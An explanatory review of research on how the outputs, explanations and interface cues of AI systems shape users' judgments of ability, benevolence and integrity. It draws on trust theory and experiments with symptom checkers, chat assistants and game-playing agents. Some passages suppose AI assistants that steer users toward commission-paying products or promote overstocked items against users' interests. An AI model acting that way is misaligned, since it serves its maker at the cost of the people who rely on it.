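# How Displayed AI Outputs Signal Ability and Benevolence to Users

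## How people come to trust an AI system from what it shows them

A symptom checker is an app that takes a patient's symptoms and suggests a diagnosis. Its result screen might show the word "migraine", the figure 82%, and a line naming one-sided headache and sensitivity to light as the symptoms that counted most. The patient cannot see the model, its training data, or who paid for the app and why, so they have to judge the app almost entirely by what is on the screen.

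The patient may conclude from the word "migraine" that the app can recognise the condition, especially if migraine was the patient's own guess. The patient may read the 82% as the chance of having a migraine, as the app's usual success rate, or just as a sign that the answer was calculated. The line about symptoms looks like an explanation of how the app reached its answer, though it may not be accurate. Nothing on the screen directly shows whether the people behind the app meant to help patients or to sell headache pills, but patients may well form a view on that too.

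Researchers in psychology, communication and human-computer interaction study such conclusions as questions of trust. They use the word *cue* for anything a system displays that a user takes as evidence of whether to trust it. The diagnosis, the percentage, the reason, the logo and the typeface are all cues.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Researchers distinguish between trusting a system and relying on it, though everyday speech treats the two as much the same. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See gave the definition that now dominates the field: trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as taking a recommended pill or leaving the autopilot on. Lee and See placed intention between the two, following a scheme from social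 psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. Often circumstances don't allow it, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller but has no time to switch it on.

Chatbot users are probably more familiar with the opposite case, relying on AI without trusting it. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for about an hour each while the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students used AI constantly even though they distrusted it, and they avoided asking teaching assistants, whom they trusted, for fear of looking incompetent. One student called AI "terrible at math" but added that, for someone stuck at two in the morning, "AI is my only option".

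Eight interviews are too few to establish how common this is, and the students were describing their habits, which nobody observed. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) provides a broader check by reviewing studies that measured both trust and dependence. On average, the correlation across people was quite low, so those who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Trust could still guide what one person does with one machine over time, which is closer to what Lee and See had in mind.

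Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would justify trust, whether or not users perceive them. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with those qualities. Lee and See collected cases of poorly calibrated trust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation.

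Calibration also depends on how closely trust follows differences in a system's ability. If a person's trust barely changes when a system goes from poor to excellent, it has what Lee and See call low resolution. If a patient trusts a symptom checker equally on colds and on moles when it is only good at colds, that trust has low specificity. So neither raising nor lowering trust is an improvement in itself. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health information from language models, cites earlier work in which lowering people's trust risked driving them away from a system altogether, without improving how well they judged it.

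### Three grounds for trusting someone, or something

The usual explanation of why one party seems more trustworthy than another comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) reviewed earlier lists of what makes a person seem trustworthy, one of which had ten items, and reduced them to three factors.

*Ability* is skill within a particular domain. A colleague with strong technical skills may be trusted with analytic work but not with visiting an important customer. *Benevolence* is how much the trusted person wants to do good for the person trusting them, apart from any profit. *Integrity* means holding to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Someone who pursues profit at all costs is acting on a principle, but most people would not call that integrity.

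Mayer and colleagues use the example of a junior employee choosing a mentor. A candidate who knows the profession and the company's politics would be able to help her, but he won't necessarily do so. Even if he is also honest, she might not confess a serious mistake to him if he has no particular attachment to her and might use the information for the company's benefit at her expense. A kind mentor could also seriously damage her career if he didn't know what to tell to whom. A perceived lack of ability, benevolence or integrity can therefore undermine trust, and Mayer and colleagues held that each can vary independently of the others. All three are perceptions, so a good swindler can appear to have them all.

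Mayer and colleagues also included a person's general propensity to trust, which varies between people and exists before they know anything about the other party. Lee and See report evidence that more trusting people are not more gullible. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

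In 1992, the engineers John Lee and Neville Moray described three grounds for trusting machines, which parallel the three grounds for trusting people published in 1995. *Performance* is what the automation does and how reliably it has done it, and corresponds to ability. *Process* is how the automation operates, including whether its algorithms suit the situation, and corresponds to integrity. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and corresponds to benevolence.

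The match is weakest between purpose and benevolence. Lee and See acknowledge that automation has no intentions, which are central to trust between people, but they argue that a machine embodies its designers' intentions. They add that users may attribute motives to a machine once it has human features such as speech. Purpose also requires less than benevolence. Lee and See describe it as the degree to which people use the automation as its designers intended, so an app designed to sell pills could fully meet this standard even if the pills didn't help its users. People still respond to statements of purpose. In work by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for started out with a high level of trust on that basis.

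### From the model to the user: MATCH

In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) proposed a model of how a user, such as a patient, forms an opinion of an AI system's ability or purpose from what is on the screen. They call it MATCH, for the AI *m*odel, the system's *a*ffordances, *t*rustworthiness *c*ues and *h*euristics. An affordance is a displayed property that suggests how something might be used, as a handle suggests pulling.

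The account begins with the qualities that the AI model really has. Liao and Sundar sort these under the same three grounds:

| Mayer and colleagues | Lee and Moray | Question about the system | Examples from Liao and Sundar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | What can it do? | Accuracy, equal accuracy across groups of people, robustness, capacity to improve |
| Integrity | Process | How does it work? | Absence of flawed logic, pursuit of the right goal, fit with accepted practice in the field |
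| Benevolence | Purpose | What did people build it for? | Intended use, protection of privacy |

Users never observe these qualities directly. In the next step, the system displays cues about them, and these cues can be misleading. For example, a symptom checker app may show an accuracy figure that developers calculated on a set of test cases. The figure stands in for the model's real accuracy on the patients who use it, but it can be out of date or flattering. In the last step, users judge the system from these cues, some by examining them closely and others by applying a rule of thumb, so two people can see the same figure and form different opinions. As a result, users can distrust a good model or trust a bad one.

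Liao and Sundar trace cues to three sources. The first is *generated content*, the system's output, such as a predicted label, a score, a list of suggestions, a paragraph or a picture. The second is *transparency*, which covers displays that help people understand the model, including accuracy figures, explanations, documentation of how and why a company developed it, and the results of any outside review. The third is *interaction*, or how people can use the system beyond reading its output. Examples include settings that a patient can change, doctors' ratings of earlier diagnoses, the choice of a chat window over a form, and the system's general appearance. Some interaction cues are connected to the model, since a setting that changes the model's behaviour shows the user some of what it can do. An attractive layout can raise trust even though it has no such connection. Liao and Sundar cite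 a survey of about 2,500 people on how they judged websites, in which respondents mentioned design more often than any other cue.

On this account, the output mainly signals ability. A user looks at the diagnosis and forms an opinion of how good the app is at diagnosing. Liao and Sundar add that users can sometimes judge a system's benevolence from when it offers or withholds help. They don't give an example, but suppose one symptom checker declines to diagnose chest pain and sends the patient to an emergency department, while another always produces a diagnosis, next to a button for a paid consultation. Even if the two were equally accurate on every case they both answer, a patient could reasonably form different opinions about whose interests each one serves.

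Transparency can affect all three grounds for trust at once. Several experiments have found that explanations raise people's trust in a model even when they should not rely on it. The usual interpretation is that users mistake the explanation for proof of competence. Liao and Sundar suggest that the explanation may instead have improved users' opinion of the system's process or its makers' intentions. Testing this possibility would require asking users about each ground separately, rather than asking a single question about trust.

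MATCH synthesizes older theories and illustrates the result with a hypothetical app. It includes no experiment and calls for research into what users actually notice. It also covers only trust in the AI model, not trust in the company that makes the product. That restriction is hard to maintain for benevolence, because the intentions in question belong to the company, and a patient looking at a screen has little reason to distinguish the company from the model.

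### Careful judgment and rules of thumb

The last step of MATCH rests on dual-process theories, which psychologists developed to explain persuasion. These theories hold that people form attitudes by two routes. In *systematic* processing, they study the content and weigh it. In *heuristic* processing, they notice a cue and apply a rule of thumb. For example, they might see that an app has a regulator's certificate and conclude that the app is sound because regulators know what they are doing. Liao and Sundar call this the authority heuristic. The machine heuristic is the rule that machines are more reliable than people, and the bandwagon heuristic is to go along with what many others appear to think.

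Which route a person takes depends on their motivation and their ability to judge the output. A doctor looking at the migraine screen can check the diagnosis against the one she would have made. The patient has no reliable diagnosis of his own to compare it with, so reading the output closely doesn't help him, however clever he is. He has to judge the app by the percentage, the tidy reason and the look of the page. Lack of time has a similar effect, because checking takes attention that a busy person needs for other things.

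*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on when people rely on AI advice, describes users' motivation to check that advice as a balance between the effort it takes and what they stand to gain. People follow wrong advice less when a right answer matters a lot to them, such as when a mistake could mean sending their boss an unprofessional email, than when they are guessing the mood of a tweet. People without expertise rely more on AI as tasks get harder, which is also when checking would take them the most effort.

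Even careful users need heuristics, because nobody can examine everything, and many rules of thumb rest on real experience. If a certificate is hard to get and bad products rarely get one, it is sensible to trust certified products, and a patient who does so may end up better calibrated than one who struggles through a page of statistics. Heuristics become a problem when a cue has little connection with the quality that people infer from it. For example, anyone can see that a diagnosis comes with an explanation, but it takes some skill to evaluate that explanation.

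Lee and See classify the bases of trust a little differently and give emotion a larger role. Besides analysis, they describe judgment by analogy, in which people place a system in a category or go by its reputation. In one experiment they cite, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. They also describe an affective route, an emotional response when a system meets or violates expectations. Lee and See thought that emotion influences analysis more than the reverse. They quote a plant operator, from a study by Shoshana Zuboff, who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire. He felt uneasy when computers took away the cues his confidence had rested on, though the new displays may well have been more exact.

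### Measuring trust

Researchers measure trust by asking people about it and by watching what they do. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (Inie, 2024) illustrates the difference with two questions from an earlier literature survey: whether a person trusts the machine's outputs, and whether they would follow its advice.

Behavioural studies usually have participants make a decision, see the AI's advice, and then decide again, as did 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review. In *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, a randomized trial with symptom-checker advice, 494 US residents without medical training rated the urgency of a fictitious case, and a mock app then contradicted their rating. A participant who switches after that has clearly taken the advice over their first opinion, while agreement with advice that matches that opinion reveals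 very little.

Simple counts of agreement can also mislead about quality. Take a checker that is right in nine cases out of ten and a patient who accepts all ten answers. The patient ends up 90% accurate and has shown no judgment whatever. To catch this, Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures in 2023 that use only the cases where the person and the AI start out on opposite sides of the truth:

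- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

A patient who accepts all of the AI's advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance. A patient who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both.

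Even these figures measure reliance, so trust has to be inferred from them. As *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out, two people can both choose to follow a system when only one of them thinks it highly trustworthy. Pal's students are an example. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), records of real conversations have the same weakness, since they preserve what users typed next but very little of what they believed or later did.

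Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude directly. McGrath and colleagues, in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), tested an established 12-item scale on AI applications and shortened it to three items. A later review, *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), notes that scores on both versions changed when experimenters changed how trustworthy the system was, and that the short version predicted people's intention to rely on the system. Intended reliance can still differ from actual reliance. The review also cautions that a score alone cannot show whether someone judged a system well, because high trust is appropriate only for a good system.

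Questionnaires also differ in what they count as trust. Some mix questions about attitude with questions about willingness to act, which is how Mayer and colleagues defined trust. A single total score also hides the reasons behind it. A patient who thinks an app is competent but self-serving could get the same middling score as one who thinks it is well-meaning but incompetent. One 19-item scale, described by Kohn and colleagues in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), avoids this in principle. It has separate parts for reliability and competence, familiarity, understanding, general trust, and the developers' intentions. Researchers can analyse each part separately, but studies up to that point had concentrated on reliability and general trust.

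## Ability and benevolence as separate judgments

A questionnaire can identify a patient who finds an app competent but self-serving only if its statements about competence don't also measure good intent. This takes some care, because everyday words such as "trustworthy" and "helpful" cover both.

### What each judgment covers

Mayer and colleagues defined ability as specific to a domain, so a judgment of ability is incomplete unless it names the task, as "good at recognising migraine" does and "a good app" does not.

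Mayer and colleagues distinguish benevolence from any profit motive. It also involves some specific attachment to the person doing the trusting. An adviser who helps a client only because the client pays isn't benevolent, however useful the help is.

Integrity requires acceptable principles but doesn't require attachment to a particular person. Mayer and colleagues describe a manager who treats most people badly but repeatedly gives one favoured employee resources at the others' expense. That employee has good evidence of the manager's benevolence but poor evidence of integrity, and may wonder when the manager will treat them badly too. A scrupulously fair examiner is the opposite case, with integrity but not necessarily goodwill toward any particular candidate.

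Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, turned these definitions into survey statements for workers at a small plastics manufacturer. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, used statements of the same three kinds about an AI assistant and added others about how much the assistant resembled a person. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, had people rate AI systems on single words and phrases, and measured warmth instead of benevolence.

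| Judgment | Sample item about managers | Sample item about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | "Top management is well qualified." | "This AI assistant has the expertise needed to analyze the Reddit post." |
| Benevolence | "Top management will go out of its way to help me." | "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind." |
| Integrity | "Sound principles seem to guide top management's behavior." | "This AI assistant is honest." |
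| Warmth | (none) | "Warm"; "well-intentioned" |
| Human-likeness | (none) | "The AI assistant feels like a person." |

Warmth is broader than benevolence because it also includes much of integrity and a person's manner. According to Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, people judge one another mainly on warmth and competence, and warmth covers friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality. A friendly manner doesn't guarantee benevolence, since a charming salesman may not care what happens to his customers. When people rate an AI system as warm, they could be responding to its tone, its honesty or its apparent aims.

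Human-likeness, which researchers call anthropomorphism, is distinct from both ability and benevolence. A confidence trickster is human but intends to cheat his victims, while a public health service's plain web form may serve patients' interests well without resembling a person.

Although these judgments are separate by definition, they can influence each other. Fiske and colleagues report that when people judge individuals, warmth and competence tend to be modestly positively correlated, which psychologists call a halo effect. When people judge social groups, the two often run in opposite directions, as in the stereotype that rich people are clever but not nice. It isn't obvious which pattern judgments of an AI system would follow, since a user could see it as an individual or as a member of a group.

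The two judgments also change each other's meaning. In Solomon Asch's 1946 experiments, students formed impressions of a person from a list of traits that included either "warm" or "cold". As Fiske and colleagues summarise the results, an intelligent person seems wise if warm but sly if cold. Similarly, a system's ability benefits a user only if the system's aims are acceptable. For example, a patient is better off if an app designed to sell unnecessary pills is bad at selling them.

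### Three test cases

Suppose a shopping assistant earns its maker a commission on each sale, and its suggestions nearly always fit what the user asked for. Its ability to match products to requests is high. The commission doesn't settle whether it is benevolent, because the maker could want both the money and a satisfied customer. Benevolence depends on what the assistant suggests when the two conflict, for example when the best choice is a cheaper product that pays no commission, or no purchase at all. If the assistant never suggests either, it is accurate but not benevolent. Integrity depends on other facts, such as whether the maker discloses the commission. An honest disclosure is evidence of integrity, but users also learn from it that the maker has a motive to sell to them.

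A user might reasonably keep using this assistant anyway. Mayer and colleagues pointed out that people can cooperate without trust when the other party's motives clearly lead it to do what they want. As long as the profitable sale is also a good purchase for the user, the user doesn't need the maker's goodwill. But it is hard to know when that stops being true, and knowing depends on how hidden aims become apparent.

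A charity might build a free symptom checker without advertising, and sincerely want to help, but the checker might often miss serious illness. This would be high benevolence with low ability. If the charity states the error rate openly, integrity may be high too, but the diagnosis is no safer to follow. *Towards the Ultimate Programming Language* (2024), a paper on trust in software, argues that people more easily forgive mistakes by those who wish them well, so benevolence could raise trust even in an imperfect AI. That is psychologically plausible, but here it would be a reason for concern, because a patient who forgives the checker for missing one heart condition may consult it again about another.

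Refusal is harder to classify. If a chatbot declines to tell a user the largest safe dose of a painkiller, the user could conclude that it doesn't know, which is a judgment of ability, or that it is protecting the user, which is a judgment of benevolence. The user could also conclude that the company is protecting itself from a lawsuit, which counts against benevolence. Refusing to help a user track down a former partner would protect somebody else. That refusal could be evidence of integrity, but not of benevolence, which Mayer defines as goodwill towards the person doing the trusting.

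Reactions to refusals are also hard to measure with questionnaires. Mao and colleagues' measures of benevolence include the statements that the assistant has the user's best interests in mind and that it is attentive to what would be helpful. A user who accepted that a refusal was meant to protect them might agree with the first statement and reject the second. Averaging the two would give a middling score even though the user had a fairly definite opinion.

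### The objection that software has no intentions

Several philosophers think that asking whether software is benevolent is a category mistake. Benevolence seems to require wanting someone's good, and on this view software wants nothing. The objection doesn't apply to ability, because a calculator can be good at arithmetic without having a mind.

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do so next Monday, but he doesn't trust her to. A man with a chronic illness does trust the doctor who has supported him for 15 years. Hatherley considers two explanations of the difference. The first, drawn from the philosophers Annette Baier, Karen Jones and Russell Hardin, is that trust requires a belief about the other's motives, such as goodwill.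 Hardin wrote that he would not "trust a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to discover and serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. The second is that trusting people means holding that they ought to do something, so that they are to blame if they fail. If an AI system misdiagnoses a patient who then dies, people blame the designers, the doctor or the hospital rather than the system. Hatherley concludes that an AI system meets neither condition, and compares trusting one to trusting the sun to rise.

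Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches much the same conclusion by listing the components of trust. A person can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. Ryan calls this the rational account of trust and argues that it is really reliance, because the system cannot betray anyone and has no suitable motive. *Keep Trusting* reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group that wrote guidelines for "trustworthy AI", called the idea behind that phrase "conceptual nonsense".

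Mayer and colleagues' theory partly supports the objection. They restricted trust to a party "who is perceived to act and react with volition", and gave the weather as an example of something the definition excludes. A farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but doesn't trust it. However, the definition requires only that volition be perceived, and a user may perceive it in a chatbot that has none.

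The comparison with the sun and the weather also suits some systems better than others. Ryan limited the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and Hatherley's examples are tools for jobs such as detecting eye disease. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) notes that most writers on the question regard AI as more than a simple artefact, so trusting its medical advice could involve more than relying on a boat to stay afloat. If a system selects actions to reach a goal, that goal can align or conflict with a user's interests, but this doesn't mean the system cares about anyone.

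### What "benevolence" could refer to instead

People who want to keep the word "benevolence" can apply it to the system's makers, as Lee and See did when they treated a machine as embodying its designers' intentions. Even Hatherley and Ryan should find this acceptable, because they assign responsibility to the people behind a system.

It is odd to credit a company with goodwill, because benevolence in Mayer's sense involves an attachment to a particular person, and a firm with millions of users has no such attachment to any one of them. In *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2025) distinguishes trust in friends, which rests on morals and reputation, from dependence on a service such as FedEx, which rests mainly on laws and technology. He calls confusing the two a category error that people make especially often with corporations. Attributing benevolence to the company instead of the software may therefore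 replace one category mistake with another. Mayer and Davis recognised a related problem. Employees in a small firm can tell who makes the decisions, but those in a large one may come to see the organisation itself as a party to trust or distrust.

Users may also not get what the makers intended. The charity's symptom checker had an excellent purpose but gave bad advice. Or one company may build a model with care and another may instruct it to promote whatever is overstocked, so that both companies' purposes shape what the user sees.

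Benevolence could instead refer to the goals that the system actually pursues. *Towards the Ultimate Programming Language* takes roughly this approach, defining a program's benevolence as how well it can understand the good of users and their social group, and work to achieve it. People can test for this without a theory of machine minds. For example, they can give the shopping assistant a hundred requests for which the best product pays no commission, and count how often it recommends that product.

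This approach keeps the word but changes its meaning, since Hardin's automaton would pass the test and he still wouldn't trust it. It also loses the distinction between benevolence and ability that the definition was supposed to protect. Understanding what is good for someone is a skill, so the charity's checker would now score low on benevolence because it is bad at medicine. A narrower version would count only what a system aims at, whether or not it succeeds. But aims are harder to infer from behaviour than results are, because a system that fails to help and one that isn't trying can produce the same output.

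The remaining option is to treat benevolence purely as something users perceive. Ryan attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who holds that people can place a sort of trust in a machine that appears as a "quasi-other", whatever its real capacities. Ryan replies that this trust is misplaced, and that it can deceive people about what AI is capable of and obscure the responsibility of the companies that make it. The view also creates a problem for calibration, because if benevolence consists only of the user's impression, the user can never be wrong about it, and a machine that successfully feigns benevolence counts as benevolent.

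*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that we treat something as a person whenever we trust or distrust it, so a case for an AI system's safety can't rely both on the system having no agency and on it being honest. The same reasoning would apply to a company that advertised its assistant as a caring companion but called it a mere tool when something went wrong.

Experiments on cues need to measure only perceived benevolence. People's answers about whether an assistant has their interests in mind can predict what they do, even if software has no intentions. Whether those answers are correct depends on the makers' purposes and the system's behaviour, which a survey of users cannot establish.

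### Shared interests and independence

People attribute intentions to software. McKee and colleagues ran nine studies with 3,300 participants, starting with three studies of 30 people each. Participants compared a virtual assistant, a recommender system and a game-playing system with everyday tools with similar uses. They credited the AI systems with more intentions and goals, and more of "a mind of its own". They said they would be more likely to thank an AI system than a tool, although they felt no more grateful to it. Thanking a system without feeling grateful could be little more than habit, so these results are weak evidence about what people really believe.

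In the next two studies, 99 and 113 people described AI systems in their own words, and software sorted the words by topic. In descriptions of systems such as Siri, AlphaGo and Netflix's recommender, about 9% of the content concerned warmth and 11% competence. The proportions were similar for systems used in hiring, health care, education and facial recognition. The software's warmth dictionary combined sociability with morality, so a remark that an algorithm was "fair and impartial" counted as warmth, though it is closer to integrity.

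A sixth study collected ratings of 15 systems from 154 people. Systems that seemed to share people's interests also seemed warmer, and systems that seemed more independent also seemed more competent. These were correlations, and the first may be partly due to overlap between the questions. The item that best matches shared interests was how "good for society" a system was, and one of the two warmth items was "well-intentioned". Someone who likes a system will probably rate it highly on both.

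In one of the experiments that followed, McKee and colleagues had 901 people read about a fictitious system called Rho, and varied the description of what it found rewarding. For example, some read that it was "designed to find it rewarding to help a partner win games", and others read that its reward came from beating its opponents. The helpful description raised perceived shared interests only slightly, from 3.15 to 3.31 on a five-point scale. People who perceived more shared interests rated Rho as warmer, but this was again a correlation, because the researchers had randomized the description and not the perception. They estimated that the helpful description raised warmth by about 0.09 points through its effect on perceived shared interests.

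Another 903 people read either that Rho could act on its own initiative or that it had to wait for a prompt. This had a larger effect. Perceived independence rose from 2.80 to 3.42, which in turn raised competence by an estimated 0.23 points.

The ninth study is the most informative because 1,040 people played a game for money with AI players that the researchers had actually trained. In each of two rounds, both players received ten tokens and chose how many to give away, and every token given was worth five to the other player. If *e* is the starting amount, *c* what a player gives and *c′* what the other player gives, the player ends the round with

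*e* − *c* + 5*c′*

Each player does best by keeping all their tokens, but both do better if both give. McKee and colleagues trained three AI players whose rewards had low, moderate or high alignment with the human's, so that the more aligned players would share more tokens. They also varied whether the AI player began choosing by itself or only after the participant clicked a button. Participants read a description of their partner beforehand.

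Participants first rated the AI player before seeing its choice, so these ratings mostly show the effect of the description. Average warmth was 2.26 for the player with low alignment, 2.80 for moderate and 3.08 for high. The researchers randomized alignment and measured warmth directly, so the effect on warmth is causal. After two rounds, when participants had seen what their partner gave, alignment accounted for about 31% of the variation in warmth, up from 9%, so the behaviour made a much stronger impression than the description.

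Independence raised perceived competence from 3.36 to 3.68 before participants saw any choices, and the difference was still there after two rounds. This result is also causal, because the same trained players appeared in both versions. It is rather worrying that a required button press made a player seem less competent without changing its strategy.

McKee and colleagues varied whether a system needed a prompt, and they summarise the result as people seeing systems that operate independently of human oversight as more competent. An assistant that starts work without a prompt can still have someone checking everything it does, and these studies don't show how people would judge it if nobody did. The main results also cover only how shared interests affect perceived warmth and how independence affects perceived competence. To show that each cue affects only one judgment, researchers would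 need to report the effects of both cues on both judgments.

### One function or three, with or without a reason

Mao and colleagues measured how each change to the display affected every judgment. In July 2026 they recruited US Reddit users to try out a browser extension that added an "AI Assistant" panel to a Reddit page, and 270 remained after exclusions. Everyone saw the same discussion of COVID-19 vaccines. About half saw a panel with only a summary of the post, while the others saw one with topic tags, a summary, a fact-check, and a label stating the number of functions. Independently, about half of all participants also saw a short section headed "Why this analysis" that gave a rationale for the outputs. The researchers had prepared and checked all the text in advance, but participants believed the assistant was working live.

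Participants then rated the assistant on six things. The table shows the standardised effect of each change, where zero means no effect, with its p-value in brackets. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the change made no difference.

| Judgment | Three functions instead of one | Rationale shown |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived range of functions | .402 (< .001) | .018 (.761) |
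| Perceived intelligence | .128 (.043) | −.018 (.770) |
| Human-likeness | .007 (.913) | .089 (.157) |
| Benevolence | .040 (.530) | .147 (.021) |
| Integrity | .090 (.157) | .103 (.106) |
| Ability | .111 (.072) | .033 (.595) |

Three of the twelve p-values fall below .05, the usual threshold. But if neither change had any effect and the tests were independent, twelve tests would still produce at least one such result nearly half the time. Mao and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest and sets stricter thresholds for the strongest. The second-strongest of twelve, for example, needs a p-value of about .008 (two twelfths of .05). After the correction, only the effect of three functions on the perceived range of functions remained significant. People who saw more functions noticed that there were more, but the experiment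 gives no firm evidence that this made the assistant seem more intelligent, more able or better disposed towards them. This effect on perceived range may not be due to the number of functions alone, because the panel with three also had more text.

The second-strongest result was the effect of the rationale on perceived benevolence. Taken alone, it fits Liao and Sundar's suggestion that explanations may improve people's opinion of the makers' intentions. The rationale had almost no effect on perceived ability or intelligence, although Mao and colleagues had predicted it would raise perceived intelligence. But the effect on benevolence had a p-value of .021, which missed the corrected threshold. Mao and colleagues also did not test whether this effect was larger than the effect on ability, and a gap between .147 and .033 could easily arise by chance in a sample of this size. The result is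 a good reason to run another experiment with benevolence as the main prediction, perhaps comparing different kinds of explanation.

The study found no clear effects on ability, but it may have missed some. The researchers chose a sample size to detect medium effects, and a quarter of the participants shown the rationale didn't report seeing one. Participants also encountered prepared text only once and had little opportunity to find out what the assistant could do.

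The other main finding comes from correlations among the ratings. People who thought the assistant more intelligent rated it higher on ability, integrity and benevolence, and the association was strongest for ability. Human-likeness also correlated with all three judgments, at .479 for benevolence and about .27 for each of the others. After the researchers controlled for perceived intelligence, human-likeness was still associated with benevolence (.335), but hardly at all with integrity (.071) or ability (.015). This time they did test the differences, and the association with benevolence was reliably larger than the other two.

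Seeing an assistant as more human-like may make it seem better intentioned, but the influence could also run the other way, or something else could explain the correlation. The experiment didn't vary how human-like the assistant was, and participants gave all their ratings in one survey. One possible explanation is the wording of the questions. Human-likeness included the statement that the assistant "has its own intentions", and benevolence included the statement that it "is concerned with helping me". A participant who agreed with Hatherley that software can't intend anything or be concerned about anyone would reject both, while one who talked about software more loosely might accept both. That alone would produce a correlation, even if neither participant had any opinion about whose interests the assistant served.

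Treating a correlation in the same data as causal would overstate the effect of displaying more functions. Participants who perceived a wider range of functions also thought the assistant was much more intelligent, with an association of .595. If that association were entirely causal, displaying three functions should have raised perceived intelligence by about .24 (.402 × .595). The randomized effect was about half that, and it was not statistically significant after correction.

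Human-likeness can be tested the same way, by changing how person-like an assistant seems and measuring each judgment separately. Mao and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Krämer and colleagues that came close to this by varying a social cue in a generative AI's interface. The cue affected perceived benevolence but not perceived ability or integrity.

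## Predicted labels and lists of suggestions

The simplest display is a label alone, such as "migraine" or "spam". Users can infer very little from it about whose interests the system serves, but they can still judge the system's ability by comparing the label with their own guess or waiting to see whether it turns out to be right. If they can do neither, they have to rely on what they believe about machines in general.

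### Agreement as evidence

A patient who already suspects migraine will probably think better of a symptom checker that gives the same answer. Whether this is sensible depends on how good the patient is at recognising migraine.

Take a question with two possible answers. Suppose the user is right with probability *h*, the system is right with probability *a*, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree if both are right, which has probability *ha*, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*). The total probability of agreement is therefore

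*ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)

| User's accuracy | Agreement with a 90% accurate system | Agreement with a 60% accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 58% |
| 70% | 66% | 54% |
| 60% | 58% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Over 20 questions, a user who is right 90% of the time would agree with the better system about 16 times and with the worse one about 12 times, a noticeable difference. A user who is right 60% of the time would agree about 12 and 10 times, and would need hundreds of questions to tell the systems apart reliably. In general, each extra percentage point of system accuracy adds 2*h* − 1 percentage points of agreement, where *h* is the user's own accuracy, so the people who most need help learn the least from agreement. For someone who is guessing, the increase is zero, and even a perfect system would agree with them only half the time.

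Agreement is more informative when there are more possible answers, because independent mistakes are less likely to match. Suppose there are ten possible diagnoses and mistakes are spread evenly across the nine wrong ones. A user who is right half the time would then agree with the 90% accurate system in 46% of cases and with the 60% accurate one in 32%. Users who guess at random still learn nothing from agreement, since they agree with any system 10% of the time.

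All of this assumes that the user and the system make mistakes independently. But a system may well share its users' mistakes, for example if it learned from labels supplied by people with the same misconceptions. In the extreme case, a user and a system are each 60% accurate and make exactly the same mistakes, so they always agree. A user who is sure of his own answers will then conclude that the system is perfect. He would underrate a system that was right precisely where he was wrong, although that system could help him more.

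In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested how people respond to a model's agreement with them when they have no other evidence of its accuracy. They asked 301 online workers to predict whether participants in real speed dating events wanted to see their dates again. The workers made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and then gave a final answer, without finding out which predictions were correct.

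People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 cases, and the majority's answer was right on 14 of them. Lu and Yin wrote three versions of the model's answers themselves. Each version got 14 cases right, but the three matched the majority's answers on 8, 14 and all 20 cases. The version that always matched made the same six mistakes as the majority, while the version that matched on only 8 got those six cases right.

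Workers then moved on to ten harder cases, on which all three versions of the model gave the same answers. When the model contradicted them, workers who had seen the most agreement switched to its answer more often than those who had seen the least, by about half a standard deviation. They followed it more whether it was right or wrong. They also rated it as more accurate, competent and reliable, although its actual accuracy was the same. Lu and Yin didn't ask about good intent, so the experiment doesn't show whether users also think a model that agrees with them means well.

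In another experiment, Lu and Yin varied how confident people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confident disagreements reduced reliance among people who had mostly agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, but made no detectable difference among those who had mostly agreed with it on cases they were unsure about. This is worrying because people who are unsure of their own judgment could be ignoring one of the few warning signs they can recognise.

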